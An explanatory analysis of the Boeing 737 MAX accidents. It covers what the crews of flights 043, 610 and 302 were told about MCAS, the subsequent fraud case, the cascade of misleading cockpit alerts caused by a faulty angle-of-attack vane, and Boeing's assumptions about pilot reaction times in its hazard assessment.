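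The EAIB considers Boeing's reply a failure that contributed to the crash, and argues that an answer would have cleared up the crew's confusion about which task came first. The NTSB disagrees, saying the reply gave specific guidance on the order of checklists because it repeated the bulletin's rule that if the stabilizer moved by itself along with the effects of a false AOA reading, "the instructed course of action is to use the Stabilizer Cutout switches".

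Both descriptions of the reply are accurate but incomplete. Webb explicitly declined to answer the question but also quoted a rule that answers part of it. The rule covers what a crew should do once the stabilizer starts to move, but not before. On flight 302, the stick shaker began about 75 seconds before the first MCAS command. During that time, the crew had to deal with a false stall warning and faulty speed readings and decide what to do about the flaps. The bulletin's condition for using the cutout switches had not yet been met. A fuller answer could have covered those 75 seconds, but nobody can know whether this crew would have received or remembered it.

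### What the crew of flight 302 knew

By March 2019, the information available to pilots had changed a great deal since the first crash.

| Crew | That MCAS exists | How its failure looks | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 043, 28 October 2018 | Not told | Not told | Runaway stabilizer procedure, learned for other faults |
| Flight 610, 29 October 2018 | Not told | Not told, and the log did not mention the previous crew's stabilizer trouble | The same procedure |
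| Flight 302, 10 March 2019 | Not named in the bulletin or directive, though Boeing's message to airlines and the press had named it | Nine possible symptoms, without the flap condition | The same procedure, with a note on trimming first and an order to leave the switches in cutout |

The cockpit recording suggests that the warnings had at least partly reached the pilots. The EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) places the first MCAS command at 05:40:00. At 05:40:35 the first officer, Ahmed Nur Mohammod, who was 25 and had 361 flying hours, twice suggested the stabilizer cutout. The captain, Yared Getachew, agreed at once, and the switches were most likely in cutout by 05:40:38. The crew of flight 610, who had no bulletin, never used the switches during more than twenty MCAS commands. Two crews are too few to prove anything, and they differed in other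 ways, but the contrast is what we would expect if the bulletin had taught pilots which control to use.

The bulletin had not made clear to this crew when to use the cutout switches. When the first officer moved them, the stabilizer stood at 2.3 units, against 4.6 before the first MCAS command. The captain had just trimmed nose-up for nine seconds, enough to cancel the second command but not the first. The bulletin's note about trimming before using the switches was meant for this situation. The EAIB argues that the note conflicted with the checklist's steps and the crew's training, in which the pilot cuts out the motor immediately and then restores the balance with the hand wheel. On this view, it would have been natural for the captain to do what he had practised. The NTSB maintains that proper use of electric trim and thrust under the existing procedures would have saved the aircraft.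 However one judges the crew, putting the most important step in an optional note at the end is hard to defend.

Neither the quick reference handbook nor Boeing's operating manual mentioned that trimming by hand could take great force, although the training manual said it might need both pilots. The EAIB accepts that the crew went against the bulletin and the directive when they apparently restored power to the motor about two and a half minutes after cutting it off. The instruction to leave the power off depended on the hand wheel working, and the documents gave no alternative if it did not.

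The EAIB also blames the wording of the bulletin for the captain's repeated attempts to engage the autopilot. The bulletin's title limited the problem to "manual flight only", and he may have concluded that the autopilot would stop it. That is only partly true, since MCAS does not act with the autopilot on, but the false AOA reading corrupts other systems either way. The evidence for the EAIB's explanation is thin. The captain never explained his reasons aloud, and the EAIB also suggests that he was following Boeing's training manual, which encouraged crews to use as much automation as possible when something goes wrong. He first tried the autopilot more than a minute before MCAS acted, which fits a habit of relying on automation at least as well. The bulletin also listed an autopilot that would not engage as one of nine symptoms, so a pilot who remembered it clearly might have recognized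 the failed attempts as a sign of the problem it described.

The false AOA reading also kept the autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically, from reducing thrust after takeoff. No crew document described this effect. The autothrottle gave no warning of it, and the aircraft kept accelerating. The NTSB again answers that the crew did not need to know why, because the procedures for a false AOA reading already told them to switch the autothrottle off. That is true, but the crew would have to find and follow those procedures while also dealing with the stabilizer.

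Flight 302 crashed after pilots had been told about MCAS, so telling them was not enough to make the aircraft safe. The crew of Flight 043 had survived without being told. But an airline has to plan for ordinary crews on a bad day, and any reliable defense had to include giving them an accurate description of the failure. The FAA had relied on the directive to keep the MAX flying while Boeing changed the software, although the agency's own estimate was that more crashes would happen without a fix. Boeing gave up the Level B position in January 2020, when it recommended simulator training.

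### The fraud case

The US criminal case addressed only whether Boeing had deceived the FAA's training board. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility and avoided a trial by signing a deferred prosecution agreement worth $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines.

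Forkner was the only person to stand trial. Prosecutors charged him with defrauding Boeing's airline customers by misleading the board about MCAS. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him MCAS had been extended to low speeds and that the company was using him as a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. The verdict means that prosecutors failed to prove Forkner had set out to cheat anyone, though the board plainly did not have the right information. Boeing's admission that its employees acted deliberately was part of a deal, and no court tested it against the evidence.

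The victims' families challenged the 2021 agreement because prosecutors had negotiated it without consulting them. In May 2024 the Justice Department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud program. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. In May 2025 the department instead signed an agreement not to prosecute. Fortune (2025) reports that under this agreement Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and safety and quality measures. O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025.

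The families appealed and lost. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (31 March 2026) that prosecutors had consulted the families sufficiently about the new agreement and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself. The court wrote in its summary of the facts that pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS caused the crashes, which is a better account of flight 610 than of flight 302. Curley (2026) reported on 26 May, in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, that the court had refused to rehear the case.

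## Alerts that pointed away from the cause

A single wrong angle-of-attack reading could cause all nine symptoms in Boeing's bulletin, because several computers on the 737 MAX use that reading and the error affects each one differently. The crews of flights 043, 610 and 302 all faced a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings. Depending on the flight, they also had cautions about the control-feel system or icing. No alert indicated that the angle-of-attack reading was false or that it was causing the stabilizer to move.

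### How one reading set off so many alerts

Each vane turns two electrical sensors, called resolvers, which measure its angle separately. One sends the angle to the computer that runs the stall warning on that side. The other sends it to the air data unit, which calculates airspeed and altitude and also passes the AOA to the flight control computer for MCAS. According to the EAIB, the air data unit checks the signal for a missing voltage, a strength outside the normal range, or an angle beyond the stops that limit the vane's travel. A vane that reads 21 degrees too high passes these checks, because a working vane can also reach that angle. None of the checks compares the left vane with the right one.

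The airspeed and altitude calculations both use the air pressure at small holes in the fuselage. The airflow around the aircraft distorts that pressure, and the air data unit uses the AOA to correct for the distortion, so a false AOA makes the correction wrong. When the crew of flight 302 moved the cutout switches, the captain's display showed 308 knots and the first officer's showed 332. The captain's altitude was about 1,000 feet too low.

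The table traces the main alerts back to the vane, using the thresholds that KNKT and the EAIB give.

| Alert | What set it off | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Stick shaker | The stall warning computer received a very high AOA | A stall, so lower the nose |
| IAS DISAGREE | The two airspeeds differed by more than 5 knots for 5 seconds | The Airspeed Unreliable checklist |
| ALT DISAGREE | The two altitudes differed by more than 200 feet for 5 seconds | The altitude disagreement checklist |
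| FEEL DIFF PRESS light | The column stayed in its stiffer near-stall setting for more than 30 seconds | A fault in the control-feel system or its hydraulics |
| "Airspeed low" voice (flight 610) | The airspeed was below a minimum calculated from the false AOA | Speed up |
| "Don't sink" voice and PULL UP message (flight 302) | The aircraft lost height soon after takeoff | Climb |
| Master caution and ANTI-ICE light (flight 302) | The vane's heater lost power | Check the probe heating |
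| Overspeed clacker | The airspeed passed the limit of 340 knots | Slow down |

The feel light is an example of an alert far removed from its cause. Near a stall, the 737 raises the hydraulic pressure in its feel system, which roughly doubles the force needed to pull the column, so that the pilot can feel the stall coming. The light comes on if the pressures from the two hydraulic systems differ for more than 30 seconds. After flight 043, an engineer in Jakarta responded to the light by cleaning an electrical connector on the feel computer. The computer then passed its test, and the aircraft took off the next morning as flight 610.

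One light on flight 302 did indicate the right part. When the left vane's heater lost power, a master caution came on and a light on the overhead panel read "L ALPHA VANE" (alpha is another name for angle of attack). But this light is on the probe-heating panel, and its message concerns ice. A heater failure also does not make the air data unit reject the vane's reading. The first officer called out "Master Caution, Anti-Ice" about five seconds after the stick shaker started, but the pilots did not read out "left alpha vane" until four minutes later, 50 seconds before the recording ended.

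The same aircraft also rocked about five degrees to each side, with no alert about it. The EAIB thinks the false reading had probably weakened the yaw damper, a system that steadies the aircraft.

### True and false alerts together

A crew that suspected a bad sensor still could not ignore every alert, because some were accurate. The stick shaker falsely warned of a stall when neither aircraft was close to one. But the two airspeed readings did disagree, and flight 302 was losing height when its ground-proximity system sounded "don't sink". The overspeed clacker also correctly warned of excessive speed.

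The contradictions also appeared on the pilots' main displays. A red-and-black band at the bottom of the speed scale marks speeds that are too low, and a similar band at the top marks those that are too high. On flight 610, a voice called "airspeed low" while the captain's display read 306 knots and the first officer's read 318. Eight seconds later, the two bands on the captain's side had merged, so his display showed no safe speed. The first officer's display had no low-speed band.

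On flight 302, the bands covered the captain's entire speed scale from the first MCAS command onward. The overspeed clacker started about 80 seconds later, and from then on the crew had a false warning of flying too slowly and a true warning of flying too fast. Pilots usually respond to these warnings in opposite ways, because lowering the nose to recover from a stall makes an overspeed worse.

Before MCAS activated, the first alerts had already changed what the pilots did. After the stick shaker started, the captain of flight 302 lowered the nose from 15 degrees to about 7 or 8. His first two attempts to engage the autopilot each set off another warning. Eighteen seconds after the shaker started, he asked in Amharic, "What's going on?"

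On flight 610, the alerts led the crew to the Airspeed Unreliable checklist. After some delay in finding it, the first officer began to read it aloud ten seconds before MCAS started its long series of commands. Two and a half minutes later, MCAS had issued ten commands and he was still working through the checklist. KNKT says the crew could not identify the problem because they could not finish the checklist.

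Finishing the checklist probably would not have helped much. Its eighth item requires the crew to compare the airspeed indicators with a table once the aircraft is "in trim and stabilized", which it could not be while MCAS kept restarting. Under the same item, a speed counts as unreliable only if it is off by more than 20 knots. KNKT found that the airspeeds on the two sides differed by about 15 knots, which was enough to set off the alert but not to meet the checklist's threshold.

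False stall warnings do not usually bring down an airliner. KNKT lists 30 flights in Boeing's records from 2001 to 2018 on which the stick shaker activated, 27 of them on 737s. Twenty-one crews returned to the departure airport, three diverted, and five, including the crew of flight 043, continued to their destination. The outcome of the remaining flight is unclear. KNKT judged that the workload on flight 610 was high but should have been manageable until the flaps came up and MCAS activated. This suggests that the alerts were dangerous mainly because they occupied the crew while MCAS was moving the stabilizer.

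### Why MCAS did not look like a runaway

The plane had no dedicated alert for unwanted stabilizer movement. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots would recognize an unwanted command by the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the extra force needed on the control column. It reasoned that if nose-down commands were "continuous", pilots would identify a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for one.

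On flight 610, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down intermittently. KNKT's timeline lists 21 commands in the last five and a quarter minutes before the captain handed over control. None lasted longer than seven seconds, and together they took up about 96 seconds, less than a third of that time. The captain answered each command with his trim switch, which stopped and reversed the stabilizer motor whenever he pressed it. A motor that has jammed on may instead keep running until someone cuts its power.

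Boeing's reasoning relied on continuous movement to reveal a runaway, but it also assumed that pilots would immediately trim away any extra force. Trimming interrupted MCAS, so a pilot who trimmed as expected would have stopped that continuous movement. A pilot who did nothing would have seen steady movement for about nine seconds, which looks more like the runaway in the checklist, but the control column would have become much heavier.

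The trim wheel wasn't a clear sign either, because the Speed Trim System also turns it and is most active during takeoff and climb, when all three crews encountered MCAS. On flight 610, the recorder shows five short bursts of automatic nose-down trim within 17 seconds while the flaps were still out. MCAS cannot act with the flaps out, so these were probably ordinary speed trim. On flight 302, the voice recorder captured the sound of the wheel six times before the crew raised the flaps. During the first MCAS command, which lasted nine seconds, the transcript includes the ground-proximity warning but no sound from the wheel. The wheel must have been turning, but other noise may have covered the sound.

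Pilots could still recognize the pattern, as the captain of Flight 043 did. He noticed that each time the first officer stopped trimming, the stabilizer moved nose-down a few seconds later. After the third time, he decided to treat this as a runaway stabilizer, even though the movement came in bursts.

The captain of flight 043 was also in a better position to notice the trim wheel moving. He had already compared the displays, found his own to be wrong and given control to the first officer, whose instruments worked. A third pilot, in the cockpit's spare seat, saw the aircraft diving while the captain reached for the handbook. On flight 610, the captain was flying and trimming while the first officer read a checklist for a different problem, so neither was free to watch the wheel. Even on flight 043, the captain found it hard to talk over the noise of the stick shaker and reported a sense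 of panic.

### The missing AOA DISAGREE alert

Boeing had an alert, AOA DISAGREE, that compared the two angle-of-attack vanes. It appears on both pilots' displays when the readings differ by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds in flight. Boeing introduced it on the 737 NG in 2006 at customers' request, and the certified design of the MAX included it on every aircraft.

The software that Boeing received from a contractor instead tied the alert to a separate AOA gauge, an optional extra, so the alert worked only on aircraft with the gauge. About 20 percent of airlines had chosen it. Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines had not, so neither of the aircraft that crashed displayed the alert when its vanes disagreed.

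Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and postponed the fix to a software update planned for the third quarter of 2020. After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing safety review board reached the same conclusion, but the company moved the update to an earlier date.

Boeing argued that pilots fly by airspeed, altitude, attitude and engine thrust, and that the AOA DISAGREE alert only adds to this information. The alert's checklist partly supports this. It warned that the airspeed and altitude readings might be wrong but gave the crew no steps to take.

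But Boeing had carried the alert's requirements over from the NG, which had no MCAS. On both aircraft, a disagreement between the vanes meant that some instruments and warnings might be wrong, but on the MAX it could also mean that MCAS was about to move the stabilizer. The alert had been supplementary on the NG, and on the MAX it had become the only direct sign of this fault.

KNKT thinks the missing alert hindered both pilots and mechanics. Pilots who had flown earlier 737s would expect AOA DISAGREE to appear if the vanes gave different readings. They had no way of knowing that their aircraft could not show it, so its absence could reassure them that the vanes were fine. The problem was arguably worse for the crew of flight 302, because Boeing's bulletin had listed the alert among the symptoms to look for.

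The AOA DISAGREE alert would have changed which procedure the mechanics followed. The engineer in Jakarta worked from the captain's log entry and used the procedure for ALT DISAGREE. He flushed the left side's air-pressure sensors, ran a test and released the aircraft. He had left out a leak test, but KNKT found that even the complete procedures for altitude and airspeed disagreements would have missed the fault, because they called only for a visual inspection of the vanes. The AOA DISAGREE procedure required the engineer to check the angle-of-attack values, which would have revealed the 21-degree error.

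This is the best reason to think the alert could have prevented the first crash. The captain of flight 043 would have had to write the alert down, but his log entries make it likely that he would have. He recorded the messages and the light that the cockpit displayed, and left out the stick shaker because he thought it resulted from the same problem.

Another safeguard failed besides the alert. Engineers in Denpasar had fitted the faulty sensor a few hours before flight 043, and the maintenance manual required a test after installation. When the NTSB and Boeing later repeated the test with a sensor deliberately set 33 degrees off, the sensor failed the test. KNKT could not establish that the Denpasar engineer had carried out the test successfully. He had not recorded the values, and the photographs he supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft.

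It is less clear that the alert would have helped a crew already in the air. On flight 302 the vane readings diverged at 05:38:44, so the message would have appeared ten seconds later, more than a minute before the first MCAS command. That is early enough to be useful, but the message does not show which vane is wrong and contains nothing about the stabilizer. The crew of flight 610 did not know about MCAS, so they would have had no reason to connect the alert to the stabilizer.

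The bulletin might have helped the crew of flight 302 connect an AOA DISAGREE alert to the cause. The alert would have been one of many messages, though more specific than the others. Even the procedure Boeing revised in 2020 directs crews who see AOA DISAGREE to the Airspeed Unreliable checklist. The vane on flight 302 failed after takeoff, so mechanics could not have used the alert to keep the plane on the ground.

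### What the rules and research say about several alerts at once

The US airworthiness rule on cockpit alerts, 14 CFR 25.1322, requires alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify the problem and decide what to do about it. Alerts must also be "readily and easily detectable and intelligible" in all foreseeable conditions, including when several alerts occur together.

Most of the MAX's alerts worked reasonably well individually. IAS DISAGREE, for instance, correctly indicated that the airspeed readings disagreed, and it had a checklist. But when several alerts appeared together, a crew could not tell from them which part had failed or which action was most urgent.

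This does not prove that Boeing broke the rule. The MAX was a new version of an older aircraft, and KNKT notes that Boeing had to show compliance with the recent standards only for areas that the redesign significantly changed or affected. In its 2019 report, the NTSB quotes the rule but does not find a violation.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's hazard assessment for MCAS "did not adequately consider and account for" how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. It also pointed out that FAA guidance lets a manufacturer assume that pilots will respond correctly partly because the manufacturer must show that its warnings minimize crew errors. Boeing had relied on that assumption without examining the warnings that a false AOA reading would produce.

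The NTSB supported this with human-factors research, citing *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (2005), by the NASA researchers Barbara Burian, Immanuel Barshi and Key Dismukes. According to the paper, pilots find emergencies harder to manage than normal flying because they are under stress and rarely get to practice the skills involved. The paper also describes how competing alerts can demand more attention than a person has, so that the pilot focuses too narrowly and responds late or in the wrong order.

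The NASA work and Randall Mumaw's *Analysis of Alerting System Failures in Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2017) also support the NTSB's view that it is critical for pilots facing several alerts to know which action to take first. This research makes it likely that the alerts slowed the MAX crews, but it does not show by how much, and the NTSB gives no figures for the delay that extra alerts cause.

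Regulators had known of the problem since at least 1996, when an FAA team reported that on some aircraft the secondary warnings from a major failure could make it "difficult for the flightcrew to discern the primary failure." The team called for better diagnostic tools, and the NTSB was still asking for them in 2019.

The NTSB compared the MAX crashes with the loss of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. That accident began with a blockage of the pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The French investigators, the BEA, found that the crew could not quickly diagnose the blockage from the succession of failure messages or connect the messages with the right procedure. They recommended that the European regulator study a dedicated warning for such cases. The recommendation was marked closed on 2 February 2019, five weeks before flight 302 crashed,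 and the regulator's response was rated "partially adequate".

Unlike the MAX aircraft, flight 447 really did stall, and its stall warning was correct. Teaching pilots to distrust a stall warning whenever other instruments conflict with it might have helped the MAX crews, but it would be dangerous for a crew in flight 447's position. Pilots need to know which sensor has failed before they can tell which warning to disregard, and the MAX crews did not know this.

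## How much time the pilots had

In its safety assessment of MCAS, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false command within three seconds. On both Lion Air flights, the pilots started pulling on the control column about that quickly. But the crews took about ten seconds to start trimming against the first command, and much longer to use the cutout switches. The crew of flight 302 used them after 38 seconds, the crew of flight 043 used them after 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and the crew of flight 610 never used them. Whether the three-second assumption looks correct or badly wrong therefore depends on which response is counted as the reaction.

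### How an assumption about pilots entered the safety case

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list the ways a function could fail and grade each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A major failure may reduce the crew's control of the aircraft, remove some redundancy or add to the crew's workload. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and how closely the manufacturer must study it.

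To rate the severity of a failure, engineers have to assume how the pilots will respond. Nine seconds of nose-down stabilizer movement is a minor problem if the pilot trims it back, but it can be disastrous if nobody does. Under its four assumptions, Boeing expected pilots to respond promptly and correctly. In KNKT's view, Boeing treated the crew as completely reliable.

Boeing was open about depending on pilots. In November 2018, American Airlines' pilots challenged the company over MCAS's single point of failure. A Boeing official disagreed, saying that the function and the "trained pilot are part of the system", according to a transcript obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, also told the committee's staff that the flight deck design was based on pilot intervention. Relying on pilots is normal in aviation, but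 a pilot can fail like any other backup. KNKT points out that the standard probability analysis leaves out human error.

Boeing graded a false MCAS command as "major" in normal flight, so it did not have to carry out two deeper studies. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers work out what happens if each part fails. In a fault tree analysis, they start with a dangerous event and work back to the failures that could cause it. KNKT thinks the first would have exposed the dependence on a single AOA sensor and the second would have shown whether the design met its numerical targets.

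Those targets also depended on the grade. KNKT gives the limit as one in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure and one in 10 million for a hazardous one. It then estimated how often the sensors fail. By the time of the first crash, about 250 MAX aircraft had flown some 2,000 hours each, or 500,000 flight hours in total. With two sensors per aircraft, that makes a million sensor hours. One failure in a million hours is a tenth of the limit for a major failure and ten times the limit for a hazardous one.

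However, one failure is very little evidence for a rate. Boeing's longer record shows 25 stick shaker activations on 737s, mostly from AOA failures, in more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one per 10 million flight hours, almost exactly the limit for a hazardous failure. This rate doesn't prove that a higher grade would have ruled out a single sensor, but a higher grade would have required Boeing to do the analysis.

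In a separate study of combined sensor failures, Boeing considered what would happen if one AOA sensor was lost and the other then gave false readings. It accepted the risk because this was extremely improbable. A false reading from one sensor alone was a simpler and more likely failure. According to a presentation that Boeing gave the FAA in December 2018, its engineers had identified that failure but decided, using their judgment, not to analyze it. They finished the study before Boeing changed MCAS and did not repeat it afterwards. Boeing concluded that none of this broke the rules, and an FAA draft review in early 2019 also found no violations.

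### Where the three seconds came from

KNKT traces the timing to FAA guidance on testing automatic flight systems. Under that guidance, recognizing a failure should normally take at least one second. During climb, cruise or descent, the pilot should then wait at least three more seconds before starting to recover. The two minimums add up to four seconds, which probably explains why some accounts of the MAX use three seconds and others four.

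Test pilots wait before correcting a failure because they expect it and could otherwise respond almost instantly. The delay stands in for an airline pilot's surprise, and the aircraft must still be recoverable after it. Test pilots had to wait at least three seconds, but Boeing's assessment, as KNKT describes it, assumed that airline crews would respond *within* three seconds. Such a test can show that an aircraft is safe if the pilot takes three seconds to respond, but it can't show that airline pilots will respond that quickly.

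Section 25.255 of the airworthiness standards also uses three seconds. It requires an aircraft to remain controllable after its trim system has run for that long at its normal rate. Boeing assessed a matching failure, in which MCAS moved the stabilizer for three seconds. The rule sets how far out of trim an aircraft must remain controllable and is not a prediction of when a pilot will act.

Boeing's assumption that pilots would trim immediately similarly came from the FAA's flight test guide. The guide allows larger control forces if they are brief, and it assumes that pilots will trim them away at once. In the passage the NTSB quotes, such forces "are not considered to exist for any significant duration". A test guide needs some way to separate brief forces from lasting ones, but Boeing used the same sentence to predict what a crew would do in an emergency.

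The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for studies supporting the FAA's recognition and reaction times and found none. It added that pilots in real accidents may take significantly longer, and that three seconds may not be appropriate. The NTSB notes that a joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that manufacturers had no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. That study also called for better ways to check how people respond to failures.

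### What Boeing tested in the simulator

Boeing tested MCAS in a simulator in 2012, under the original limit of 0.6 degrees. Pilots faced an unwanted stabilizer movement in level flight and in a wind-up turn. Boeing rated the failure "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in the wider range of conditions that includes the wind-up turn. The pilots could recover using the elevators alone. They felt the column grow heavier and saw the trim wheel turn, but received none of the alerts that accompany a false AOA reading.

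After Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees in March 2016, it reviewed the grade and left it unchanged. KNKT's report gives two accounts of that review. In its analysis, KNKT writes that pilots in the simulator tested only the high-speed limit of 0.6 degrees, not the low-speed limit of 2.5. An earlier chapter relays Boeing's explanation that pilots flew the full command at low Mach numbers and rated it "minor". The NTSB also mentions that pilots did a new evaluation in the motion simulator after the change, which gives Boeing's account some support. Neither account includes a test with the accompanying alerts.

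A "minor" rating at low speed is plausible for a single command, since a given stabilizer movement has less effect at lower airspeeds. Boeing reasoned that the old rating still applied because the high-speed case was more severe and its limit on stabilizer movement had barely changed. This treats low and high speed as separate cases, but a stabilizer that moves 2.5 degrees at low speed stays there as the aircraft accelerates, unless someone trims it back. Flight 302 exceeded its 340-knot speed limit within about 80 seconds of the first command.

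Boeing did not test repeated MCAS commands in its hazard assessment. Its engineers and test pilots discussed them and decided a series was no worse than one command, because the pilot would trim each one out before the next. That conclusion is correct if the pilot always does so. The reasoning appears in an email summarizing a meeting on 22 June 2016, and Boeing later acknowledged that it was not in the formal certification documents.

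Nine days before the meeting, a test pilot flying at low speed had found MCAS countering his attempts to trim. When an engineer asked what would happen with a faulty AOA reading, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another wrote that he did not consider the trimming problem a safety issue, except that pilots could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Those at the meeting decided to raise the AOA at which MCAS came on, to stop it from interfering in that maneuver. They saw no need to redesign MCAS for a faulty sensor, because other systems such as the stick shaker would also react and MCAS was "small in comparison".

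The engineers had noticed the faulty sensor, the repeated commands, the growing mistrim and the stick shaker. They took the stick shaker as a reason to worry less about MCAS, but on the accident flights it made MCAS harder to notice.

### The ten-second test

Boeing also had evidence that a skilled pilot could be slow to react. On 1 November 2012, one of its engineers wrote to two test pilots about a simulator session in which the stabilizer had run away during a wind-up turn. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, recognized the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and judged the result catastrophic. According to Boeing's later documents, the aircraft had gone too fast and the pilot could not stop it.

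The engineer asked whether training would make pilots quick enough to justify rating the runaway "hazardous". The alternative was to rate it "catastrophic", "with the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing chose "hazardous" for this case, on the condition that pilots were trained to recognize the runaway and worked as a team.

Six versions of an internal Boeing document, dated from July 2015 to June 2018, repeated both response times. They called four seconds "typical", although the email describes only two pilots, one of whom took more than twice as long. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* lists an expected response of four seconds or less among the reasons for the "major" grade. At least four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA prepared, approved or received the document. Boeing told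 the House committee that it could find no record of sharing the document with the FAA.

The slow test was more severe than anything a working MCAS could have done in 2012, although the committee presents it as a response to an unwanted MCAS command. According to Boeing's document, the stabilizer in the test kept moving until the pilot stopped it. MCAS at the time would have stopped by itself after about two seconds, when it reached its limit of 0.6 degrees. A wind-up turn is also harder on the aircraft than a normal climb. The test's ten seconds were therefore not a deadline for the crews of flights 610 and 302.

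In other ways the test was easier than the accidents. The pilot faced no false stall warning, was trained to test aircraft and was presumably expecting some kind of failure. Even so, the response was too slow. After Boeing raised the limit in 2016, a working MCAS could run for about nine seconds at low speed, so a slow response mattered more than it had at the time of the test.

Michael Teal, the former chief engineer of the 737 MAX program, told the committee's staff that he had first heard of the result while preparing for his interview in 2020. He said he had always known that a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, gave a similar answer to a written question about the test, describing a runaway as a well-known event for which pilots train. Both statements are true, but neither addresses the result, which suggested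 that a pilot might not intervene in time.

The condition that pilots receive training is also hard to reconcile with Boeing's later decisions. KNKT found that the course for pilots moving to the MAX did not cover the runaway stabilizer procedure, which 737 pilots had already learned. Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of that course too.

### What each second cost

Under the original limit, the pilot's reaction time made little difference. A false command ended before the three seconds were up, and even a pilot who waited a minute faced only 0.6 degrees of mistrim. The new limit let a false command run for about nine seconds, so a pilot who reacted more slowly within that time would face a larger error.

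The table applies MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees a second to flight 302, whose stabilizer stood at 4.6 units when MCAS first acted.

| If the first command stopped after | Stabilizer movement | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 seconds (the original limit) | 0.6 degrees | 4.0 units |
| 3 seconds | 0.81 degrees | 3.8 units |
| 4 seconds | 1.08 degrees | 3.5 units |
| 9.3 seconds (the revised limit) | 2.5 degrees | 2.1 units |

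On flight 302 the first MCAS command ran for about nine seconds, which would have taken the stabilizer to about 2.1 units. The NTSB's account of the flight data shows that the captain began to trim about three seconds later but only partly corrected the movement. He trimmed against the second command for nine seconds, which cancelled only that command and left the stabilizer at 2.3 units. His first, shorter press had therefore recovered about 0.2 units.

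An uninterrupted MCAS command takes about eight and a half seconds to move the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.3 units. The crew worked for 38 seconds before cutting out the motor, and the stabilizer ended up where it would have been if they had ignored the trim switches and used the cutout switches after eight and a half seconds. After 38 seconds the aircraft was also flying faster, which made the same stabilizer error harder to hold against.

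At the same rate, MCAS could drive the stabilizer from level to its nose-down stop, 4.2 degrees away, in about 21 seconds at the fastest. That includes 15.6 seconds of movement and a five-second pause between two commands, but not the time the pilot spends on the trim switch. This is a worst case, in which the pilot taps the switch just long enough to reset MCAS and barely moves the stabilizer back.

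A pilot who fully trims out each MCAS command starts from balance when the next one comes. The time available after the first command therefore depended on how completely the pilot corrected each one.

### Pulling, trimming and diagnosing

The flight recorders show three separate responses to MCAS, each with its own cause and delay.

| Response | What prompts it | Recorded delay | Effect on MCAS |
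|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling the column | The nose drops or the column pulls forward | Under 2 seconds on flight 610, 2 to 3 on flight 043 | None |
| Pressing the electric trim switch | The column stays heavy | 10 and 8 seconds for the first two commands on flight 610, about 12 for the first on flight 302 | Stops the current command |
| Using the cutout switches | The crew decides that the stabilizer is running away | 38 seconds on flight 302, 3 minutes 40 seconds on flight 043, never on flight 610 | Stops all commands |

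Boeing's assumed reaction time of three seconds fits pulling back on the column, which is close to a reflex and requires no knowledge of the stabilizer. KNKT observes that the Lion Air pilots were reacting to the force on the column, not to MCAS itself. But pulling back did not stop the stabilizer motor, because the column cutout was disabled.

The pilots took longer to trim, partly because pulling back on the control column had worked. A pilot who has the nose back under control has less reason to trim immediately, and KNKT calls the delay understandable. The first MCAS command therefore ran for nine or ten seconds on all three flights. If a crew had stopped it after three or four seconds, the stabilizer would have moved only about one degree.

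Several minutes of practice did not bring the flight 610 captain's average response down to three seconds. Over the 21 commands before he handed over control, he let MCAS run for an average of about 4.6 seconds each time, long enough to move the stabilizer about 1.2 degrees. But making each correction large enough mattered more than starting it a second or two earlier. The captain trimmed enough to keep control, holding the stabilizer above 5 units. His first officer then took over and made shorter corrections, and the mistrim grew.

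Boeing set no time limit for diagnosis because it did not think the crew needed one. In its analysis, pilots could control a false command with the elevators or trim, and the cutout switches were "available but not required". KNKT rejects this, citing flight 043, where only the switches stopped the commands. But KNKT also accepts that a pilot could keep control by trimming fully after each command. Boeing's claim was therefore right in principle, though the pilot would have had to correct the same fault several times a minute for the rest of the flight without falling behind.

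Even the crew that survived needed a long time to diagnose the fault. The captain of flight 043 used the switches after noticing three automatic movements, although KNKT counts twelve by then. He had made an urgency call more than two minutes earlier, and the controller was leaving the crew to deal with the problem.

The crew of flight 610 made no such call and spent much of their time on other tasks. After the captain asked for the Airspeed Unreliable checklist, the first officer took 66 seconds to find the page. While he was reading it, the controller gave them five new headings in a little over two minutes. When investigators later recreated the flight in a simulator, the pilots taking part said that the radio calls significantly increased their workload. KNKT believes the controller would not have asked for so many turns if the crew had declared an emergency.

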